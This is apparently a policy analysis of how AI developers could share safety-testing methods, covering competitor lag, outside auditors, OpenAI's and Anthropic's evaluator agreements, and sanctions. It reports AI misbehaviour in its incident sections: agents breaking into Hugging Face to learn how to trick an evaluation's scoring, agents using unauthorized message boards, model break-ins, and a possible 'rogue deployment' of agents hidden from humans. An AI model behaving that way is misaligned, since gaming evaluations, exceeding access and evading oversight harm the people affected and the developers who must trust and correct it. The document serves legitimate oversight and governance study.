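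| Outsider's lag | 1-month review | 2-month test | 6-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | −1 | −2 | −6 |
| 4 months | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 7 months | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The example covers only one model. If the developer keeps working on the next model while it tests this one, every release comes 2 months late and the lead stays at 2 months. If it halts all development during each test, it loses another 2 months per model, so the lead is gone after the second model and the outsider is ahead after the third. Tests that delay only release are therefore much easier to sustain, but they don't protect anyone from a model that causes harm inside the company.

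This suggests that the longer a method could delay a model, the more developers need to join. A method that never delays a model by more than a month or two can work even if developers four months behind stay out. A method that might stop a model for six months needs every developer within six months of the frontier to join, or some other way of slowing those that don't. Otherwise, stopping puts careful developers at a disadvantage and the public faces a dangerous model anyway. This is why some safety frameworks contain escape clauses that cite rivals.

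A lead is useful even if the outsider eventually catches up. A developer whose model can find new software flaws could use a four-month lead to help companies fix them, so that the outsider's model does less damage when it arrives. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. These open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, so more attackers can afford to use them.

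### What the lag figures leave out

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's 4-month gap could be nearly 8 months, and a 6-month stop would still leave the frontier almost 2 months ahead of open models. According to the analysis, though, the larger figure may be too high, because testers often reach open models through third-party hosting companies, which may run them badly and lower their scores.

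The figures measure how long an open model takes to match an older closed one, rather than how far it trails the current best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general capability in June 2026, matching a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The figures don't show how long GLM's successors would take to close that 9-point gap.

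They also compare open models with closed ones, whereas the comparison that matters for an agreement is between members and non-members. A closed developer at the frontier that refuses to join has no lag, so even a one-month review puts rivals that joined behind it. For SAFA, Meta may matter more than any Chinese laboratory. Comparisons of published models also leave out models that companies use internally before release and those that a government builds in secret.

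Finally, the outsider's pace might change if the leaders stopped. Many observers suspected that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, although Kahn presents this only as speculation. Outsiders can't copy a model that hasn't been released. If a stop cut the outsider's pace in half, 4 months of catching up would take 8, and the careful developer would still be 2 months ahead after a 6-month stop. But an outsider could also speed up by hiring researchers or winning customers frustrated by the stop. Nobody has measured either effect.

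### What can reach a developer that hasn't joined

Chip and cloud suppliers can act before a dangerous model exists, because training one takes a great deal of advanced hardware. A cloud company could require any customer who uses more than a stated amount of computation to follow the shared method. US export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, but they are meant to slow Chinese developers and don't require testing. According to Kahn, some observers thought Moonshot might have obtained Nvidia's best chips despite the controls. Controls also make diplomacy harder, since a developer already cut off from American chips loses little by ignoring an American method. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but its promises there concern its own models, not its customers'.

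Platforms that host open-weight models could refuse to list models without test results. Hugging Face, one of the largest, signed the Paris call. Refusal would make an untested model harder to find and less respectable to use, and most businesses would probably choose another. It would not stop a determined attacker, who can get the file from another site, and it can't undo earlier downloads. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* likewise notes that no laboratory can enforce safeguards once a model's parameters are public.

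Government buyers can demand test results from any company that wants a contract, whether or not it has joined an agreement. A rule that applied to the whole US market, as Hassabis eventually wants, would cover more companies. Kahn compares this to drug approval, where many countries rely heavily on American decisions. But he notes that such a rule would not affect a model a foreign government built for its own military. It would also have little influence on a developer that gives its model away and doesn't depend on American sales.

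State institutes can test a published model without its developer's consent. In July 2026 the British and American institutes did this with Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. One test measured how far a model could get in exploiting known flaws in Chrome, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

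Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. An interval like this lets institutes test a model while it can still be recalled. They can warn defenders and ask the developer to delay publication, but they can't force it to. Eleven days is also too short for a trial with human novices. A longer interval would be a modest request of open-weight developers, because customers could use the model in the meantime.

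In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. Their promises included testing their models for flaws and setting up safety teams, but they set no common thresholds for danger. The record of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments isn't encouraging. Still, it might be easier to add a shared test to commitments Chinese companies have already made to each other than to a document written in Washington.

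Beijing seems unlikely to restrict open-weight releases. In July Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI, which Kahn thinks reduced speculation about export controls on its best models. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. A realistic first use of the dialogue would be to agree on a few narrow tests, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons, because neither government wants terrorists to have such help. Each country could use the channel to warn the other about an accident at home, but the channel doesn't require anyone to test a model. Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20, which includes both countries, to assemble a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation, according to The National, but such a coalition may leave out the countries whose developers matter most.

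### The precedent of gene synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, because a customer could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both customers and the sequences they order, although no general law required this. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, which is far more than one would expect from Barrett's model of voluntary agreements. Screening is cheap relative to most orders, and no supplier wants to have sold a pathogen to a terrorist.

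The remaining 20% matters more than its size suggests, because an attacker can choose where to order. Suppose every member screens perfectly and an attacker picks suppliers at random, with an 80% chance of reaching a member each time. The attacker then has about a 49% chance of finding a supplier that doesn't screen within three attempts. An attacker who knows which companies are members needs only one attempt. Membership doesn't guarantee good screening, either. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, including consortium members, and that 36 had shipped them.

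The US government tried to get suppliers outside the consortium to screen by influencing their buyers. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, though a 2025 executive order called for revising it. The framework gave these suppliers a commercial reason to adopt the consortium's practice without forcing them to join.

AI developers can copy this arrangement for models they sell through their own servers, where they can refuse a user or withdraw a model. It works poorly for open-weight models because a developer that joins an agreement can't control copies people have already downloaded, whereas a DNA supplier that starts screening can screen every later order.

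## Checking whether developers comply

The chance of catching a developer that doesn't follow a shared method depends on how much of its work outsiders can see. The table lists seven ways of checking, roughly in order of strength.

| Method | Access it needs | Breaches it can catch | Breaches it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | None | A missing report, or one that contradicts the developer's own policy | Anything the developer hides or hasn't noticed |
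| Public scorecard | Published documents and answers to a questionnaire | A promise with no published evidence behind it | False claims and unpublished failures |
| Test of a released model | An ordinary account, or the downloaded parameters | Weak safeguards; scores that nobody can reproduce | Tests skipped before release; harm during internal use |
| Test before release | An early version, ideally without refusal training | Capabilities the developer underestimated | Changes made after the test; harm during internal use |
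| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, code, records and staff | Skipped steps, ignored warnings, selective reporting | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Investigation after an incident | Logs, the models involved, the staff who responded | Failed safeguards and missed warnings | Breaches that cause no visible incident |
| Reports by staff | A safe way to speak | Deliberate concealment | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |

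Investigations and staff reports can reveal the most, but they depend on an accident happening or someone having the courage to speak up, so a shared method also needs routine checks.

### Checks from outside the company

Some self-reports are easier to test than others. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping human-level AI controllable but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. Outsiders can't tell whether such a plan exists. OpenAI's answers to the institute named the outside bodies that had tested its o3 model and described which versions they received. Any of those bodies could contradict a false answer, so OpenAI's claim is more credible than Zhipu's.

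Public scorecards collect and compare such statements. They are good at showing when a document is missing, as they did with the Seoul frameworks, but a company that lies convincingly scores as well as an honest one.

Outsiders can test a released model without trusting the developer's account of it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as flattery, self-preservation and helping with misuse (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, a US government body, found two security flaws in the released ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.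 By then customers were already using the product. Testing a released model also can't show whether the developer ran the tests it had promised before release.

A test before release can prevent that exposure, provided the developer doesn't change the model afterwards. *Scheming research*, a list of assessments by Apollo Research, an evaluator that specializes in deceptive behaviour, records that Apollo tested a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and the list records that too. A shared method should require testers to disclose such refusals. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully announce that an outside body had worked on its model without mentioning that the body reached no conclusion.

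Outside testing carries its own risks because evaluators often run a model with its safeguards lowered. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond a test's intended boundaries.

All these checks focus on models that the developer has released or is about to release. METR went further in its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used them. METR needed this access to conclude, in its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing.

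### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

An embedded evaluator has standing access inside the developer. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI too, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

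The agreements refer repeatedly to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at some point in its training. They also refer repeatedly to reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards the model for good results.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developer, whether they have tried it, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions |
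| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Findings, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
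| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the computations inside the model | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI has also "preliminarily agreed" to a second METR assessment, covering the systems that monitor its agents, but they have not settled the scope. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six weeks with about eight more in early 2027. That round would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which comes closest to checking compliance.

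The agreements fall well short of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its main complaint is supported by a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

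OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of a first trial, especially one that no law required, but it does less to justify the gap between the agreements and what Altman had promised two months earlier.

The choice of evidence matters as much as the amount. If one record in 1,000 shows serious misbehaviour, an assessor that reads 3,000 records picked at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the developer picks the records, finding no misbehaviour proves much less. METR's terms mention sampling, which could be random, while Apollo and Transluce receive "selected" models.

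Apollo's publishing terms are better than its terms of access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

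METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had less freedom in a trial at OpenAI that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions.

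None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. For a shared method, this is the biggest gap, because all four could go well while OpenAI skipped a required test on another model. The agreements may still meet the White House Accord's December deadline for hiring an auditor. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents them as support for its Accord commitments.

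### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has given METR much broader access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers have work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

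METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may describe any removed material in general terms and say whether it considers the removal justified. Because METR can examine practices as well as models, it could in principle find that Anthropic had not followed a shared method. It will not be clear how well this works until METR publishes something that Anthropic dislikes.

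Anthropic sorts its assessors into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Assessors in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Assessors in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A company could therefore advertise an "independent evaluation" from any of the three tiers, and readers would have to look up which one it meant.

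Developers have reason to limit evaluators' access. They worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and criminals may find it easier to steal from an evaluator than from a large company. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case, but it found a bug that had left some data from non-public models exposed in principle. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

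These risks justify issuing company laptops and keeping model parameters on site, but they are a poor reason to stop an evaluator from asking an employee whether a required test took place.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, investigate. It first allowed them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They received about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including the agents' written reasoning.

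The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had reported elsewhere.

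Within these limits, the investigation produced a detailed public account of why the agents acted as they did. They joined the attack mostly to learn how to trick the evaluation's scoring system, a motive that security logs alone would probably not have revealed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions. But the investigators were not allowed to answer the questions that matter most for compliance, such as whether OpenAI had the safeguards it should have had.

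The investigators also lacked the time to read the material themselves, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. The agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. The investigators could not experiment on the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

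Greenblatt still called the data that OpenAI provided "an excellent precedent", and no developer was required to provide that much. A shared method could improve on it by fixing the terms before an incident, because a developer that negotiates afterwards knows what it would prefer to keep out of the investigation. The parties could agree which incidents trigger an investigation, that the investigation covers safeguards and earlier warnings, and that the developer preserves the logs and the models involved. METR has proposed some of this. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

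### Staff who report breaches

Employees know about decisions that never appear in a document. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

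Both accounts could be true. An employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has cleared may break a rule on sensitive information while helping the evaluator do its job. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the employees shared. After the dismissals, other staff who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less.

Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches its team and isn't on the approved list. Such an employee therefore couldn't report a skipped test to Apollo without OpenAI knowing. A shared method could let any employee report possible breaches to the evaluator in confidence, while still requiring the evaluator to protect trade secrets. Employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the evaluator should treat a report as a reason to check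 the records, not as proof.

### Who pays and how few assessors there are

An auditor who depends on a client's money has a reason to please the client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The paper names other ties that can have the same effect, including shares in the audited company, regular contracts with a single developer and the hope of a job there.

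AI assessors have made different choices about taking money from developers. METR takes no payment for its assessments. Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded work by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, but said in a blog post covered by CNBC that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Goodfire may have had the most to gain from pleasing OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests that it values its independence, but its main audience is still OpenAI's researchers.

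An assessor that refuses payment from developers can still depend on them in other ways. A model developer had given METR the credits that were stolen, and OpenAI covered the cost of the AI agents that analysed the Hugging Face records, about $400,000 at list prices. METR also showed its security post to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording. None of this shows that METR softened a finding. But even an unpaid assessor needs an invitation, and a developer can stop inviting one that embarrasses it.

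The assessors are also far smaller than the companies they check. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but METR clearly has much more money than it did. In 2024 the philanthropic Audacious Project committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND, according to RAND (2024).

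Researchers are now harder to find than funding. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR has placed six researchers at Anthropic. Placing six at each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take 36 people, most of its staff. Requiring embedded evaluators at every company will mean training many more of them or accepting weaker checks at some companies.

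### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence that an auditor's incentives change what it reports comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had to send the state regulator yearly pollution readings from an outside auditor, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

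The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the same measurements.
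- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest auditors.

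Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the reformed system relative to the other plants, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

Common funding would transfer to AI most easily. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to revenue, and the fund could hire the assessors. The fund wouldn't need a regulator to start. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a boiler explosion killed a worker at a German brewery in 1865. The association was the first of the inspection bodies now known as TÜV.

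Re-checks would also work for AI, at least for capability tests. A second team could repeat a random sample of an assessor's tests on the same version of the model, provided the developer has kept that version and recorded the settings. Judgements about alignment are harder to re-check. The Gujarat engineers could take another reading from the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model's reasoning shows an intention to deceive. Paying assessors for accuracy would be risky for the same reason, since it could reward them for agreeing with each other.

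Random assignment is difficult because there are few assessors and each has its own speciality. Apollo and SecureBio, for example, could not easily do each other's work. The fund could draw lots among the assessors qualified for a given task and rotate them every year or two, which would at least stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one.

The fall in pollution may have no equivalent among AI developers. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants, and it concentrated on the worst offenders, which also cleaned up most. Under a voluntary method, no authority can punish a developer that receives a truthful but damning report. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect that similar rules would make audits of AI developers more honest, but much less reason to expect that developers would change their behaviour in response.

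### Grading how much assurance an audit gives

A developer can announce either a six-week review of selected documents or a year of employee-level access as an "independent audit". Accountants partly solve this problem by distinguishing two levels of assurance. An auditor giving limited assurance reports that it found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong, while one giving reasonable assurance has gathered enough evidence to state that they are right.

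Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop something similar for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-wrote, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, which is close to current practice, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. That level is meant to be strong enough for an international treaty, under which governments would have to rely on audits of each other's developers.

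By this standard, OpenAI's four agreements probably belong near the bottom, since they are short and OpenAI selects much of the evidence. Anthropic's agreement with METR seems to belong somewhat higher. A shared method could require the first page of every outside report to give the report's level, who paid, who chose the evidence and which questions the assessor could not answer. It could also require a higher level for more capable models.

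Grading audits may lead a developer to aim for the features that earn the grade, such as a minimum number of days on site, and neglect the ones that don't. Advertising could also easily present a high grade as a sign that the model is safe, when the grade only measures how thorough the audit was.

### Signs that a check has become a formality

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations need measurement standards, a way to report failures to the right people, a duty to fix them and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, they could become a "checkbox exercise". An outsider can look for more specific warning signs:

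- Results cluster just below a threshold, as they did in Gujarat. If the limit is 15 percentage points of uplift and most reports give 13 or 14, someone should repeat the tests.
- The developer announces a release date before the assessor has started, and no finding ever moves it.
- The developer chooses the records and the staff that the assessor sees, and the report doesn't mention this.
- The report lists no questions that the assessor was unable to answer.
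- The developer says it has fixed the flaws, but nobody checks. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published the summary of their summer trial.
- The scope stays narrow from one round to the next, even though the developer described the first round as a pilot.
- Assessors that publish critical reports don't get invited back.

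## Attaching consequences without a regulator

Catching a developer that broke the method changes little if the developer loses nothing by it. A breach stops paying when

q × L > G

where G is the developer's gain from the breach, L is its loss if someone acts on the breach, and q is the chance that this happens. If a breach gains $1 billion and q is 0.25, the loss has to exceed $4 billion. Detection alone isn't enough. If outsiders notice half of all breaches but someone imposes a cost for only half of those, q is 0.25, not 0.5.

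### What a month's delay costs

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.65 billion a month. Suppose a developer of that size has to delay a new model by a month for testing. Assume the model would raise sales by 20% and half of any lost revenue would have been profit. The delay then costs the developer about $0.57 billion. In a worse case, a rival releases first and also takes 5% of the developer's existing sales for a year, bringing the total cost to about $2.3 billion. The table shows how large L has to be in each case.

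| Chance that a loss follows (q) | Loss needed if a month costs $0.57 billion | Loss needed if a month costs $2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 0.25 | $2.3 billion | $9 billion |
| 0.1 | $5.7 billion | $23 billion |

The percentages are guesses. New models clearly matter to sales, since models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. But many of the customers using them had probably switched from an older Claude model and would have kept paying for the older one. The example also leaves out the chance of a permanent lead, which could be worth more than any fine.

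Shorter tests reduce the gain from skipping them. If the same tests took a week, the delay in the milder case would cost about $0.13 billion. With q at 0.25, a loss of about $0.5 billion would be enough to offset what a developer saves by skipping them.

### What private parties could do

The last column below uses the same assumptions. If q is 0.25, a sanction must cost at least $2.3 billion to deter a breach in the milder case.

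| Who acts | What triggers it | Used on an AI developer? | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and public | A visible incident or a missing report | Yes, often | $0.34 billion if 1% of sales disappear for a year |
| Industry body | A finding by other members | No known expulsion | Almost nothing today |
| Business customers | Fear of harm to themselves | No known case over a skipped test | $6.8 billion if Anthropic's two largest customers left for a year |
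| Government buyers | Whatever the government wants from the developer | Yes, against Anthropic for limiting uses of its models | Federal contracts, and customers who follow the government's lead |
| Insurers | Claims, or a poor risk assessment | No known case | A higher premium or no cover |
| Investors | Bad news about growth or lawsuits | Yes, over slower growth | $13 billion for shareholders if a $1.3 trillion company loses 1% of its value |
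| Chip and cloud suppliers | Terms in a supply contract | No known case over safety | Possibly the whole business |
| Employees | Loss of trust in the company's leaders | Yes | $0.57 billion for each month that departures delay a model |

Publicity works best when the problem is easy to fix, as when criticism led Google to publish its missing model card. ITPro attributes OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors partly to political pressure. OpenAI announced them the week California sued it, but they probably took longer than that to negotiate, so the earlier months of bad news are a likelier cause than the lawsuit. There is less evidence that publicity drives customers away. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, and by the end of that quarter it had disclosed several break-ins by its own models. Revenue had grown much faster in the second quarter, but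 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition.

A company expelled from an industry body loses only the benefits of membership. Today, a developer that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling the same models to the same customers. This would change if large buyers or insurers required membership.

Some customers are big enough to put pressure on a developer by themselves. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and that observers widely believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft. Either could write the shared method into its contract and leave if Anthropic breached it. But SpaceX owns a rival developer and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so both have reasons to stay or leave that are unrelated to safety.

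The US government has already used its buying power to press a developer to drop restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A government could also use this power to punish companies that break safety limits, but developers can't assume that it will always want to.

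### Why insurers and investors may not help

Insurers could charge less to developers that follow the method, which would give developers a reason to comply even if no accident ever happens. But an insurer would base the discount only on losses it would have to pay, and Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage, and compliance cuts its yearly probability from 1% to 0.5%. Compliance then saves the insurer $5 million a year on average and everyone else almost $2.5 billion. Even if the insurer passed on its entire saving, the discount would be far too small to pay for a month's delay.

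Investors have much more money at stake, but so far they have reacted to slow growth. Hürriyet Daily News reports that shareholders were floating a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic in mid-August, and that expectations fell to about $1.3 trillion after growth slowed. The difference of about $700 billion is more than a thousand times the cost of the month's delay in the milder case. Anthropic warned investors that, because of the precautions it takes, less cautious rivals might improve their models faster than it does.

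Anthropic's investors also have little formal power. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the seven founders jointly own a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Outside shareholders could sell in protest if the company broke a promise, but they couldn't outvote the founders. The same control lets the founders resist shareholders who want a faster release. Investors could have more effect by suing, which shareholders can do if a listed company misleads them, including about its safety practices.

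### Suppliers and staff

A cloud company could do more harm to a developer than any court by cutting off its computing power, since the developer couldn't train or sell models without it. But the cloud company could also lose money. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. Google and Amazon are its suppliers, resellers and shareholders, so if they cut it off, they would lose a large customer and reduce the value of their stakes in it. Google also competes with Anthropic, so a cut-off would look like an attack on a rival even if Anthropic had failed to follow the shared evaluation method. A supplier's threat to refuse extra capacity for one untested model would be more credible than a threat to end the whole contract.

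Employee pressure has sometimes changed a company's decisions. In 2018, after staff protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. But Google later dismissed employees who protested against another government contract, as Wildeford points out, and it withdrew the promise in 2025. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. They were not demanding stricter safety rules, but they showed that staff can get a board's decision reversed when almost all of them act together.

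This source of pressure may be weakening. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. If a company needs fewer people to build its next model, its employees can put less pressure on it by refusing to work.

### When a broken promise becomes a false claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. If a company says it tests every model for 30 days before release but tests for only ten, its claim could be deceptive. The FTC could sue even if no law required 30 days of testing, because the offence is the false statement.

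The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled claims over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. A penalty of that size would deter the breach in the milder case with q at 0.25, but a developer may not worry much about a penalty seven years away.

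The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since that summer over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, with demands of more than 50 pages each. It also plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

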